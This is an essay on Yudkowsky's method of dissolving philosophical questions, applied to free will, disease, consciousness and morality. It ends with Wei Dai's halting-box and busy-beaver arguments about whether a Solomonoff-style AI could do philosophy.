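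Suppose Ann thinks that colour matches the category 95 per cent of the time, and Ben thinks the same about metal. Using otherwise identical figures, Ann calculates a 68 per cent chance that the object above is a blegg, and Ben calculates 32 per cent. They agree about every feature of the object but disagree about what it is. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in the argument about Pluto. He thought that even the people who called it a fight over definitions were still arguing about how to connect the central unit.

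The calculation doesn't show that the question is empty, however. Suppose one machine makes the bleggs and another makes the rubes, and both sometimes get a feature wrong. Then each object came from one machine or the other, even if its features leave you at 50 per cent. The calculation would be the same, but this time there would be something you didn't know. To tell the two cases apart, you have to know whether there is any further fact behind the features, and Network 2 doesn't include that information. Yudkowsky could settle the matter for bleggs because he invented them. In philosophy, people often disagree about whether there is a further fact, as when they argue over whether a complete description of someone's brain would leave out anything about their mind.

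### From the tree to a method

Yudkowsky applied the idea to philosophy in general in *Dissolving the Question* and two more posts from March 2008. Together, the posts describe a method with five steps:

1. Notice that a dispute continues even when both sides agree on everything anyone could observe.
2. Stop arguing for either side.
3. Ask what process in the mind would make the question feel open.
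4. Describe that process in enough detail to account for each intuition behind the dispute.
5. Check whether you are still puzzled. If you are, keep looking.

According to *Wrong Questions*, a sign that a question needs this treatment is that you can't imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. Nobody knows what Queen Elizabeth I was thinking when she woke up on her fortieth birthday, and perhaps nobody ever will, but possible answers are easy to imagine. It is much harder to imagine a world in which "sound" really means vibrations and doesn't mean hearing. If someone replies that this is simply the world where "sound" means vibrations, Yudkowsky would ask them to describe what would be different in that world without using "means" or any synonym.

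His hardest example was "Why does anything exist at all?" He admitted that he didn't know the answer, but he predicted from his experience with other questions that the question would go away once he understood how his own mind was misleading him. The cue gives this prediction only weak support, because what people can imagine depends on what they know. Plenty of educated people in the nineteenth century couldn't imagine how chemistry could account for a living thing, and much of the answer turned out to be chemical.

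The advice to stop arguing applies even to people who are winning. Yudkowsky thought that many philosophers have a dangerous instinct to answer any question they are given. More careful philosophers define their terms and then ask the question again, and others try to prove that it is meaningless. He thought that such a proof could be correct and still leave the work unfinished, because it doesn't explain the psychological fact that so many people find the question meaningful.

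For the third step, Yudkowsky used what he called a simple trick in *Righting a Wrong Question*, replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The original question may have no answer, since free will may not exist or the idea may not make sense. But the person asking does have the belief, and something must have caused it.

The trick also works on ordinary beliefs. Yudkowsky asked why he believed that he was wearing socks. He believed it because he could see them, and he could see them because light had bounced off the socks on his feet and reached his eyes. When he traced the belief back, he found real socks. If you see a lake in the desert and trace that belief back, you may find only a mirage. The trick doesn't assume that a belief is false, so you can use it before you know whether a question is confused.

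The method also works on some paradoxes. If "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. You can get lost trying to work out which it is. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that if you instead ask why it seems to be both, you can watch your mind loop as it tries to interpret the sentence. This suggests that a grammatical sentence doesn't always make a claim that could be true or false.

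Readers found gaps in the argument. One asked who had guaranteed that every belief has a definite cause, which is itself a philosophical claim. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had described how light travels from the socks to the eye but had skipped the hardest link, which is how the brain recognises socks even when they are blurred, rotated or full of holes. This left his account incomplete by his own standard, since he had told readers that they couldn't just say they believed in free will because they had it, and had to break the causal chain into small steps that weren't confusing.

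A third reader worried that people would use the trick to avoid hard questions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Before it was proved, someone who asked why they believed it might have realised that they did so only because nobody had found a counterexample. If they also thought that generalising from examples can never prove anything, they might have decided that it was pointless to ask whether the theorem was true, and given up. They would have been right about where their belief came from, but giving up would have been a mistake, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s by working on the original question.

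Yudkowsky replied to his critics that a full answer to "Why do I think so?" would contain whatever information they had hoped to get from the original question. He did not claim that the two questions were the same. His reply seems right for the socks, because the causes of the belief lead back to the socks. It is less convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the complete causal history of a mathematician's belief in it in 1980 did not include a proof.

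### Explaining how a confusion arises

The fourth step requires an explanation of how a confusion works. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky distinguished this from arguing that the confusion exists or explaining why it exists. He made up an example of a failed explanation, in which hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and therefore had more children, so their descendants believe in it too. He called this completely bogus. It gives a reason for the illusion but doesn't describe what happens in the brain of someone who has it.

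He made up a similar story about the tree. Perhaps people who admitted that an argument was meaningless lost status, so humans evolved an instinct to argue about words. Even if this were true, it wouldn't help you much in predicting which words people will argue over. Network 2 does better, because it suggests that they will argue when something has only some of the features that usually go together, as with the tree in the empty forest, and will rarely argue about typical cases.

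Yudkowsky wanted a "stack trace" of the intuitions behind a dispute. A stack trace shows programmers how a program reached an error by listing the functions that were running and which one called which. A stack trace for a philosophical intuition would list the mental operations that lead to it, and each operation would have to be simple enough that nobody finds it mysterious.

Much shorter explanations are easy to offer. *How some algorithms feel from inside*, a list on a LessWrong mirror site, collects one-line explanations, such as that believing in essences is how a classifier feels from inside, or that surprise is how updating feels. These may be good hints, but they only name a process. In *How An Algorithm Feels*, Yudkowsky, Vladimir Nesov and others warn that just saying "An algorithm does it!" might as well be an appeal to magic. Similarly, LessWrong's reference page on dissolving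 questions treats telling an evolutionary story as a standard way for an attempt to fail.

### Finding the mechanism

The method specifies what to look for, but Yudkowsky gave no rules for finding it. He wrote that thinking of a good hypothesis about a mental process is much harder than refuting a confusion, and is "an entirely different art". He set free will as homework, and readers commenting on *Dissolving the Question* suggested several mechanisms, including an inability to model one's own choices and the habit of punishing people.

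One of those readers showed how to test such a suggestion. He had proposed that people feel free because they can't model their own decision-making. He then realised that if this were the full explanation, people should think that they have free will and that others don't. Most people don't think this, so he concluded that his answer was wrong or very incomplete. This ordinary scientific test would help a machine choose between mechanisms that somebody had already thought of, but it wouldn't help the machine come up with them.

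Without tests like this, people can easily settle for a plausible story. A commenter on *Righting a Wrong Question* pointed out that people know very little about their own mental processes, so someone could invent a story about where a belief comes from and use it to explain away something real. The commenter accepted that a well-supported explanation would probably be right, but thought a conjecture wasn't enough.

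Yudkowsky's explanation of arguments about the tree was a conjecture. He described the central unit as a metaphor, said that neither network was biologically realistic, and reported no experiment testing whether people's brains work this way. Like Sloman's POPEYE, Network 2 shows one possible mechanism, and a different one might produce the same arguments.

This matters little for the tree, because people can settle that dispute without knowing anything about the brain, just by noticing the two meanings of "sound". The network explains a mistake that everyone can already recognise. Nobody has established independently that a question like why anything exists rests on a mistake. A convincing mechanism would have to both explain the puzzlement and justify dropping the question, and the tree example is evidence only that a mechanism can explain the puzzlement.

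### Knowing when you are done

The last step relies on a feeling. Yudkowsky wrote that a dissolved question leaves nothing behind, and that even a vague dissatisfaction is a sign that you haven't finished. He thought the experience of dissolving a question was unmistakable, so you will know when you are done. But "the reverse implication does not hold", because you may believe that you are done when you have only refuted something.

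So lingering puzzlement is supposed to show that you aren't done, which makes it a useful reason to continue. But a procedure also needs a reason to stop, and the absence of puzzlement is a much weaker one, because you can stop feeling puzzled before you are done.

A commenter called Robin raised a further problem. If you know that people can feel done when they aren't, you should doubt your own feeling, so it seems that even someone who really is done can't know it. Yudkowsky replied that people who are awake can know they are awake, even though people who are dreaming often don't know they are dreaming. He offered a series of bets to anyone who claimed not to know whether they were awake. Robin answered that nobody would have to pay up on a bet made in a dream, so the bets would apply only to people who were awake and would prove nothing.

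Robin also argued that if the two states feel different, it should be possible to recognise false completion too. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that it requires having experienced both and staying on your guard. Someone who understands classical mechanics mathematically shouldn't easily believe that they understand string theory, but someone who has never understood any physics may be fooled. This is sensible, and practice may well make people better at telling real understanding from the imitation.

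But physics students can work through problems and compare their answers with those in the book, so they learn which feelings of understanding to trust. Another commenter described a similar check for whether he is dreaming. He holds his nose and tries to breathe through it. He trusts this test because he has always been able to breathe in dreams and never when awake. A philosopher who feels that a question has gone away has no comparable way to check that feeling.

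The feeling can also mislead. You might stop being puzzled because you have grown tired of a question or because everyone around you treats it as settled, or you might stay puzzled by a correct explanation until you get used to it. For example, someone who learns that light is an electromagnetic wave may feel at first that this leaves out what light really is. By Yudkowsky's rule, they should take that feeling as a sign that the explanation isn't finished.

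A programmer would find the last step even harder, because an AI might not feel puzzled at all. A machine built like Network 1 would never wonder whether an object was really a blegg, so it would pass the check without having explained anything. That would be harmless with bleggs. But if its design also kept it from finding consciousness puzzling, it would pass just as easily, whether or not people had been right to be puzzled.

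## What dissolving settled: free will, disease, consciousness and morality

Yudkowsky published his own answer to the free will homework in June 2008. Over the next few years, he and other forum writers tried similar explanations for morality, disease and consciousness. They often found a plausible mental process behind a puzzling belief, but finding it didn't tell them whether to give up the belief.

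### What a chess program could have done

The simplest planning programs start with a current state, a goal and a list of actions. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky described how such a program searches. It marks as reachable every state that an action leads to from the current state, then every state it can reach from those, and so on. Once it marks the goal as reachable, it has a plan. For example, a driver in San Jose who knows the road to San Francisco, and the road from there to Berkeley, can plan a route to Berkeley. The program has to treat its actions as reachable from the beginning, because otherwise the search could not start.

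Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with mazes, dominoes and car journeys, but it is also easy to see in a chess program. Suppose a program with no randomness compares three moves, scoring each by the net material it would gain. Taking a pawn with the queen wins 1 point but lets the opponent take the queen, which is worth 9, so it scores −8. Exchanging a bishop for a knight scores 0, because each is worth 3. Moving a knight to attack the king and a rook together wins the rook and scores 5. The program plays the knight move, and would do so every time it reached this position.

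The program has to treat all three moves as open until it has finished comparing them. It can't skip the comparison and go straight to the move it is bound to choose, because the comparison determines that move. After the game, you can truly say that the program could have taken the pawn, since the move was legal and the program would have played it if it had scored highest. The same isn't true of moving a rook diagonally, which is illegal. So "could" marks a real difference between moves, even in a machine that would always have made the same choice.

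Yudkowsky thought that people have a built-in planner of this kind, and that its "reachable" label feels like being able to do something whenever you want. The planner also labels some things as ruled out, such as building a perpetual motion machine. When people hear that physics is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is ruled out in the same way. But their planner has labeled those actions as reachable, so determinism seems to contradict something they can feel.

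Yudkowsky's solution was to read "I could" as "I could, if I wanted". In this sense, a man who isn't suicidal could jump off a cliff, although the state of his brain may make it physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky warned that this sense is easy to confuse with another, which is about probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" doesn't mean "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to".

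In *Thou Art Physics*, also from June 2008, Yudkowsky described a second source of confusion. People picture "me" and "physics" as two causes competing to decide the future, so if physics decides everything, there is nothing left for them to do. They don't make this mistake about a hand and its fingers because they can see that the fingers are parts of the hand, but they can't see that atoms make up a person. Yudkowsky treated people as part of physics, which determines the future partly through them. He called his position "requiredism" because planning requires a world where actions have regular effects.

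### What the mechanism adds to compatibilism

Compatibilists, who think that people can have free will even if physics is deterministic, would already accept most of this. In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore suggested that "I could have done otherwise" may just mean that I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to. Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" is almost the same analysis. He added an explanation of why so many people find the analysis hard to believe, and a type of program in which you can point to the label that "could" refers to.

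The mechanism doesn't help much with an old objection to Moore. A woman with a severe phobia of dogs would stroke the dog in front of her if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose it, and many people would say that she couldn't have stroked it. Her planner might still mark the action as reachable, because there is nothing wrong with her arm. Yudkowsky's example of the cliff suggests he would accept that she could have done it, in his sense of "could". But that isn't the sense people have in mind when they decide whether to blame her, since nobody blames a chess program for losing, although it also marks moves as reachable.

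A commenter on *Thou Art Physics* suggested instead that people feel free because they are complex machines that really are partly random. Yudkowsky's account doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a deterministic planner could have the feeling. He didn't need to show that humans are deterministic, since he was arguing that the feeling isn't evidence either way.

### Two experiments on free will

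Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people without philosophical training judge these cases. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described two universes to about 40 undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Universe B is the same except that human decisions don't have to turn out the way they do. Nearly all the students thought our universe was more like B.

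Nichols and Knobe then asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72 per cent said Bill was fully responsible.

Yudkowsky's explanation roughly predicts the first group's answer, because people who think determinism rules out every action but one should also think it rules out responsibility. But the story about Bill changed most people's verdict without changing the physics or the actions open to him. Something other than a planner's labels must have affected their judgement, perhaps their anger at Bill.

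Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, tested something closer to the picture of "me" competing with physics. They had 249 undergraduates read about deterministic worlds and say whether people there have free will and deserve blame. The students also rated statements such as that what people want has no effect on what they end up doing. Determinism doesn't imply this, because people's wants can be among the causes of what they do. Students who agreed with these statements were much less likely to think that people in these worlds were free or responsible, with a correlation of about −0.7.

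This fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis well, but the correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. In *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013), David Rose and Nichols argued that people first decide that nobody in a deterministic world is free, and then conclude that wanting and deciding make no difference there. Both experiments are good evidence that many people have the intuition and that it depends on how you describe the case. But neither examined how people plan, so the idea that the intuition comes from a label in a search process is still a conjecture.

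### Is obesity a disease?

The method worked better on a practical dispute. In his LessWrong post *Diseased thinking* (2010), Scott Alexander imagines an obese woman, Sandy, who asks her family and doctor for advice. Her husband tells her to stop overeating and go to the gym. Her doctor says that obesity is mostly genetic, and recommends a diet pill and a consultation about surgery. The two seem to disagree about whether obesity is a disease.

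Alexander listed six things that people expect of a disease: it has a biological cause, the patient can't control it by willpower, it is rare, it is unpleasant, it is clearly separate from the normal range, and doctors treat it with methods such as drugs or radiation. Cancer has all six. Obesity arguably has a biological cause, is unpleasant and responds to medical treatment, but it is hard to argue that it has the other three. Alexander thought that once you know this, there is no further fact about whether obesity is really a disease, just as there was none about whether a strange object was really a blegg.

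People keep arguing about what counts as a disease because they use the word to decide how to treat each other. If they consider Sandy's obesity a disease, they think she deserves sympathy and may take a pill for it; otherwise, they feel entitled to blame her and call the pill a quick fix. Alexander proposed answering these questions about blame and treatment directly. He argued that people should condemn someone for a condition only when this reduces the condition enough to be worth the hurt feelings. Shouting at cancer patients makes them miserable and cures nobody, while telling a lazy person to get up might work. Whether to condemn obesity therefore depends on how well condemnation works and what other treatments exist.

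He saw no good reason to deny people an effective treatment, even if willpower could also solve the problem. He argued that anyone who thinks easy cures stop people learning responsibility should also favour addicting schoolchildren to heroin, so that the children could learn responsibility by quitting. This argument is a little too quick, since you can oppose giving children heroin simply because it harms them. But he was right that people rarely value the lesson enough to want more addiction.

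Disease is probably the clearest success of the four cases, because it is hard to say what further fact about obesity anyone would be missing. But explaining the word "disease" didn't settle how to treat Sandy. For that, Alexander relied on two philosophical positions, that all behaviour has biological causes and that blame is justified only by its results. Someone who thinks people can deserve blame will still want to know how much control Sandy has over her weight, even after giving up the word "disease". Also, suppose scolding a hundred smokers leads ten to quit and makes the rest unhappy. Applying Alexander's rule means comparing the two effects, and someone has to decide how much each one matters.

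Doctors, insurers and courts need categories, so they can't always do without the label as Sandy's family could. In later writing, including *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander maintained that an apolitical classification of mental disorders is somewhere between undesirable and impossible. That fits his 2010 analysis, because people who know a label will affect who gets blamed or treated have a reason to argue about its boundaries.

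### Consciousness and the AI that can't be told about pain

Consciousness is much harder to dissolve, because many people think that explaining why they believe in experience would leave out the experience itself. In *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012), Mitchell Porter warned LessWrong that its plans for a Friendly AI left out qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels.

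Porter thought that a program learning from data could work out only which states cause which others. For example, it might learn that stubbing a toe causes state X in a person and that X makes the person shout, but not that X hurts. Someone would have to tell it that X is pain, and designers with a mistaken theory of the mind would build that mistake into the AI. He considered this a greater danger than building in the wrong physics, because an AI can test rival physical theories by checking their predictions.

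One reader called this a category error, like complaining that the science of circuit design is incomplete because it doesn't account for the parts of a computer program. Another pointed out that a description can leave out the name of something without leaving out the thing. You could list the thousand brightest objects in the sky without mentioning the Evening Star, and it would still be on your list, as Venus. These replies show that pain could be a physical state under another name. Porter could answer that people have discovered that the Evening Star is Venus, but nobody has similarly shown that pain is a pattern of computation.

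His own alternative was less convincing. He recommended transcendental phenomenology, which studies the structure of experience from the inside, and suggested that consciousness might depend on quantum entanglement in the brain. He admitted that he hadn't verified phenomenology's claims himself. The practical problem remains even if you reject both ideas. A reader asked why anybody building a useful AI should care about qualia, and the answer was that an AI can hardly behave ethically without knowing who is conscious.

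Porter also doubted the idea of simulating human researchers until they agreed that they had solved such problems. In what appears to be an exchange with Dai in the comments, Yudkowsky had doubts too. He wrote that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and that he would distrust anyone who claimed to have a program that needed a thousand years of computing time to solve free will. Dai asked how likely it was that a single procedure could solve every philosophical problem. Yudkowsky replied "Very low, of course," but added that science had turned out to be something like a single procedure for all empirical problems. If he was right about philosophy, each confused question may need its own explanation, and programmers couldn't write the method once and leave the AI to apply it.

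### Why people say that consciousness is puzzling

The philosopher David Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, proposed a research programme much like the one Yudkowsky had described for free will. Chalmers had earlier named the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people think and say there is a hard problem. Saying something is behaviour, so scientists could in principle explain it without first agreeing on what consciousness is.

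Some responses to Chalmers proposed a mechanism. Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson suggested in *Bayesing Qualia* (2019) that the brain infers qualia the way it infers dogs and cats, as hidden causes that help it predict its sensory input. On their account, the brain is unusually certain of its inferences about qualities such as how red something looks. People can therefore imagine being wrong about the whole outside world while the redness stays the same, which makes redness seem separate from the physical world.

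In 2017, Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program to illustrate another explanation of this kind. The program, which few people would call conscious, reasons about its own perceptions and reaches some conclusions that resemble the ones people find puzzling. Anyone can run it and follow each step, a standard that Yudkowsky's conjecture about free will didn't meet.

Even a complete explanation might not end the dispute. Keith Frankish, who responded to Chalmers in *The Meta-Problem is the Problem of Consciousness* (2019), is an illusionist. He thinks people are mistaken in believing that they have qualia, so for him nothing would remain to be explained. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is real and that people are more certain of it than of any theory. He could accept every detail of the mechanism and still ask why it comes with experience. To Frankish, that would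 be like asking whether an object is really a blegg after all its properties are known.

Yudkowsky's last step was to check whether you are still puzzled, and by that standard Chalmers hasn't finished dissolving the question. But if Frankish is right, the mechanism that makes people puzzled would keep working after they understood it, so they would stay puzzled however good the explanation was. Similarly, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them.

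### Morality as a very large computation

Yudkowsky used his planner again in *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008). Suppose a train is heading for a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch would stop the train. If you should save the child, you should flip the switch, and if pulling a string flips the switch, you should pull the string. "Should" spreads backwards from results to actions, "could" spreads forwards from actions to results, and the planner has a plan when the two labels meet.

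For a simple machine that saves children, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thought that for a person, "should" stands for a computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. Nobody can write this computation down, because it is too large and people don't have access to the workings of their own brains.

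He still thought an action can truly be right or wrong, even though rightness isn't a physical ingredient of the action. To explain this, he imagined people whose brains automatically tag every group of objects with the remainder after division by five. To them, 17 objects would look "remainder-2-ish". They would be wrong to take this for a physical property like electric charge, but it would still be true that 17 leaves a remainder of 2.

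The computation also stays the same when your wishes change. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because "wrong" refers to the computation you meant before you took it. Yudkowsky concluded that he had explained why morality seems objective without explaining morality away. He accepted that none of this would persuade an AI that only wanted to make paperclips.

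A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked Yudkowsky to summarise his position, and whether he meant that morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through. Yudkowsky had written something close to this, saying that people who argue about morality are comparing guesses at what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He left the details of this extrapolation for another post.

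For a programmer, most of the difficulty is in the details. An AI working out what would sway you has to count arguments that persuade by giving good reasons and ignore those that persuade by flattering you or wearing you down. Yudkowsky wrote that what counts as an argument is itself part of the computation, so the AI would need some of the answer before it could start. The same person might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, and then "right" might not refer to any single computation.

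### When a cause counts against a belief

In all these cases, explaining where a belief came from isn't enough to show that it is false, because every belief has causes, including the true ones. Yudkowsky knew this and had used his socks to illustrate it. To dissolve any question, the method needs some way to tell a belief about socks from a belief about a mirage.

The best reply is that some causes would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will show 20 degrees in any weather, so knowing that it is stuck removes your reason to trust its reading. In Pollock's terms, that knowledge is an undercutting defeater. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses this kind of argument against the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. Evolution favoured the moral attitudes that helped our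 ancestors to have children, and she thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched independent truths.

Under Bayesian updating, learning that you would have been just as likely to believe a claim if it were false removes your conviction as evidence for the claim, but doesn't give you evidence against it. Suppose you would give the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true if you ignored your own conviction. If you were 90 per cent likely to end up convinced when the claim is true and 10 per cent likely when it is false, your conviction raises that chance to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. If you then learn that you were 90 per cent likely to be convinced either way, the chance returns to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63), or 30 per cent.

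You also can't do this calculation until you decide what the claim means. If "I could have done otherwise" means that you could have acted differently if you had wanted to, the planner's label is fairly reliable, and tracing the belief to its cause supports it. If it means that physics didn't determine what you would do, the feeling is no evidence, because the planner would have produced it either way. The belief has the same causal history under both meanings. People who disagree about free will often disagree about which meaning matters, and describing the planner won't settle that.

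So the method needs a separate rule for when to dismiss a question. One natural candidate is to dismiss it when the belief behind it would have arisen whether or not it was true, and when supposing there is a further fact wouldn't help explain anything else. This rule works well for the question of whether obesity is really a disease. People disagree about how to apply it to consciousness, because Porter and Chalmers regard experience as something a theory has to explain, while Frankish thinks only the belief in experience needs explaining.

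The rule gives a worse result for morality. You can explain why people pull children off railway tracks without supposing that it is right to do it, so an AI that followed the rule strictly might dismiss the question of whether it should save them. Yudkowsky and Street both kept morality by concluding that moral truths depend on what people value. That may be a good answer, but they reached it by arguing about what "right" means, and neither had a rule that would have led a machine to the same conclusion.

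## Why a utility maximizer might be unable to do philosophy

Street and Yudkowsky dealt with morality by arguing about what "right" means. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai asked how people can have such arguments at all. He thought that some highly intelligent minds couldn't, including expected utility maximizers, the forums' usual model of an advanced AI.

He started with the claim that people building a Friendly AI would have to either solve most of the open problems in philosophy or solve metaphilosophy itself, and would have only decades to do it. He hoped to make a start on metaphilosophy by explaining why human philosophy works as well as it does. Many people would deny that it works, so he first had to show that philosophy had made progress.

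Dai's example was probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They later studied gambles, began to treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and worked out Bayesian updating, expected utility and the universal prior. By 2010, some, including Dai, had concluded that even these ideas were probably wrong or incomplete.

One reader objected that professional philosophers don't agree about any of this. Dai thought almost all of them accepted Bayesian updating and expected utility. Another reader guessed, from talking to philosophers, that about 80 per cent weren't familiar with either. A philosophy graduate student reported that few epistemologists reject the idea that degrees of belief should behave like probabilities, but that many doubt it will help with the questions they care about. So there may be real agreement among the specialists, though less than Dai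 claimed for philosophers in general.

### Does probability theory count as philosophy?

Other readers thought that Dai was giving philosophy credit for mathematics. One asked him to define philosophy, which the post hadn't done. Another complained that he counted mathematics and economics as philosophy when he needed a success, but contrasted philosophy with mathematics elsewhere in the post. Dai answered that making a subject mathematical requires philosophy, because real problems aren't already stated as equations. His critic replied that Galileo and Newton had made physics mathematical, and that he wouldn't call their work philosophy. Nine years later, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai offered a working definition of philosophy as what we do with confusing questions, or with questions that we have no established method for answering.

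That is close to a view popular in the 2010 comments, that philosophical questions become part of other subjects once they are answered. A sceptical reader therefore asked how many productive fields had split off from philosophy in the last 30, 100 or 150 years.

One commenter answered that no field had split off from philosophy in the last 30 years, and arguably none had in the last 150. Some historians date biology's split to the work of Darwin and Wallace in the 1850s and 1860s, but he thought naturalists were already doing recognisable science by the late 1700s. Wilhelm Wundt ran controlled experiments in psychology in the late nineteenth century, but research on the nervous system had begun decades earlier. Someone who had read William James's *Principles of Psychology* thought this dated psychology's split too early, because James was still mixing experimental results with arguments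 about souls. Another reader added logic as an example. Much of it had become mathematics by about 1930, and Saul Kripke's work on the logic of possibility, from around 1960, is now important in computer science.

These dates depend on what you count as a split, and people tend to recognise one only when the new field has grown large. A sceptic could also easily give the new science all the credit. Still, the pattern suggests that one way philosophers help other subjects is by finding how to divide a confusing topic into parts that people can study. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* later proposed something like this as the central algorithm of philosophy. But a programmer would still need to know how to find the right division.

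### The box that answers every halting question

If people can do philosophy, it isn't obvious why they evolved the ability. Dai called evolution "lazy and shortsighted". It couldn't have selected for philosophical ability because someone would later need to design a Friendly AI, and he couldn't see how the ability would have helped people who foraged or farmed. He also didn't think it comes automatically with intelligence. An agent with the universal prior could be extremely good at learning and planning, but he thought it could never discover that its prior was wrong.

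He had worked out an example on a mailing list five years earlier. It involves the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. Suppose that some program, H, could. You could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

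Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined that aliens contact Earth and offer to sell boxes that solve the halting problem, one question an hour. The aliens say the boxes can do what no program can because some of the laws of physics are uncomputable. Such a box could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. You could write a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. If the box showed that this program never stops, you would know that the conjecture is true.

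The aliens provide a free sample but don't let anyone open it. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and many people are ready to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior. It announces that the probability of such a box existing is zero, so the sample must have been right every time by chance, and it forbids the sale.

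The AI's prior covers only what some program can generate, and no program can generate a complete list of right answers to the halting problem. A program could store the right answers to the first thousand questions and guess after that, and it would pass the first thousand tests. But any program that keeps answering must eventually get a question wrong. The AI therefore assigns zero probability to the claim that the box is always right, and no evidence can raise it. A person might think the aliens were almost certainly lying and still be willing to change their mind.

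A more powerful prior has the same problem. A prior based on computers that have a halting box inside them would give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those computers. Dai had also considered weighting each object by the length of its shortest description in set theory, which can describe far more than programs can. This prior gives zero probability to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true, because no finite description in the language of set theory picks out all of its truths.

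*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a more general argument, adapted from a puzzle about "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to name the number in twelve. For any proposed prior, there is a smallest number whose probability falls below some extremely small limit. That description is short, so a prior that favours simple things should give the number a reasonable probability, but by definition the proposed prior gives it a probability below the limit.

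Dai collected these arguments in a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), and readers challenged the one about the number. They objected that the number's description has to include the prior, which might be very long. They also objected that the universal prior counts only descriptions a computer could use to calculate the number, and this description may not qualify. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds the number, and that he didn't see how to rule this out. He wanted either a method of induction that allowed for such devices or a good reason for assigning them zero probability.

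### What the agent can still predict

Yudkowsky thought Dai had misunderstood what the universal prior does. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by starting with this prior and applying Bayesian updating. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes the prior as a mixture of all computable probability distributions. Yudkowsky argued that it therefore includes every computable way of predicting the world, even if the world itself isn't computable. He wrote in 2010 that "the human is in there somewhere", because if human brains are computable, the mixture also includes the predictions of a person who believes in the box.

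The mixture limits how badly the agent can predict. If a program has a weight of 1/1,024 in the mixture, the agent gives any series of observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program gives it. The program's predictions therefore can't be more than 1,024 times better overall, however long the series is.

The agent can learn to use the box in the same way. If the box's answer is that a program will stop, the agent can check by running the program until it does. It can't finish checking an answer that a program will run forever, but it would catch a mistake if the program stopped. Suppose the agent compares two prediction programs, A and B. A predicts that every check will agree with the box, while B gives each check a 50% chance of agreeing. B starts with 1,024 times as much weight as A. Each successful check doubles A's weight relative to B's, so the two have equal weight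 after 10 checks, and A has 1,024 times as much as B after 20.

The trusting program predicts what you will see when you check the box's answers. Neither it nor any other program in the prior describes a device that solves the halting problem. But its predictions are enough for most purposes, and an AI that reasoned this way would probably have let people buy the box. One reader who had defended Dai's example withdrew his argument after spending two days working through Yudkowsky's.

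The agent could even believe in a very good imitation of a halting box. Another reader described a box that gives the right answer whenever there is a proof of it shorter than some astronomical length. A program could do this in principle, so the agent would give the imitation a probability above zero. Even with all the computing power in the universe, nobody could tell it from a real halting box. In a reply to the 2005 post, someone who signed as Ben had similarly argued that such paradoxes never arise in the experience of any finite system.

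Dai accepted much of this for predictions that give a probability as an ordinary number, but he thought a person could still make better decisions. In his example, a sequence consists of runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, and the lengths of the runs are busy beaver numbers. A busy beaver number is the most 1s that any program of a given size can print before stopping. These numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can calculate.

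In each round, you bet on the next symbol. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and otherwise pays nothing. A bet on 1 always pays 1/2¹⁰⁰. Someone who knows how the sequence works will nearly always bet on 1. They can't calculate when the next 0 will come, but they can prove that the runs of 1s soon become so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than 1.

The agent keeps looking for a simple pattern. After each 0, it thinks that the next run might be twice as long as the last one, or that its length might be the last one's squared. Each of these guesses has a probability above 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the agent bets on 0 in the rounds where they predict it and misses the small payment. It makes this kind of mistake in every run and falls behind without limit.

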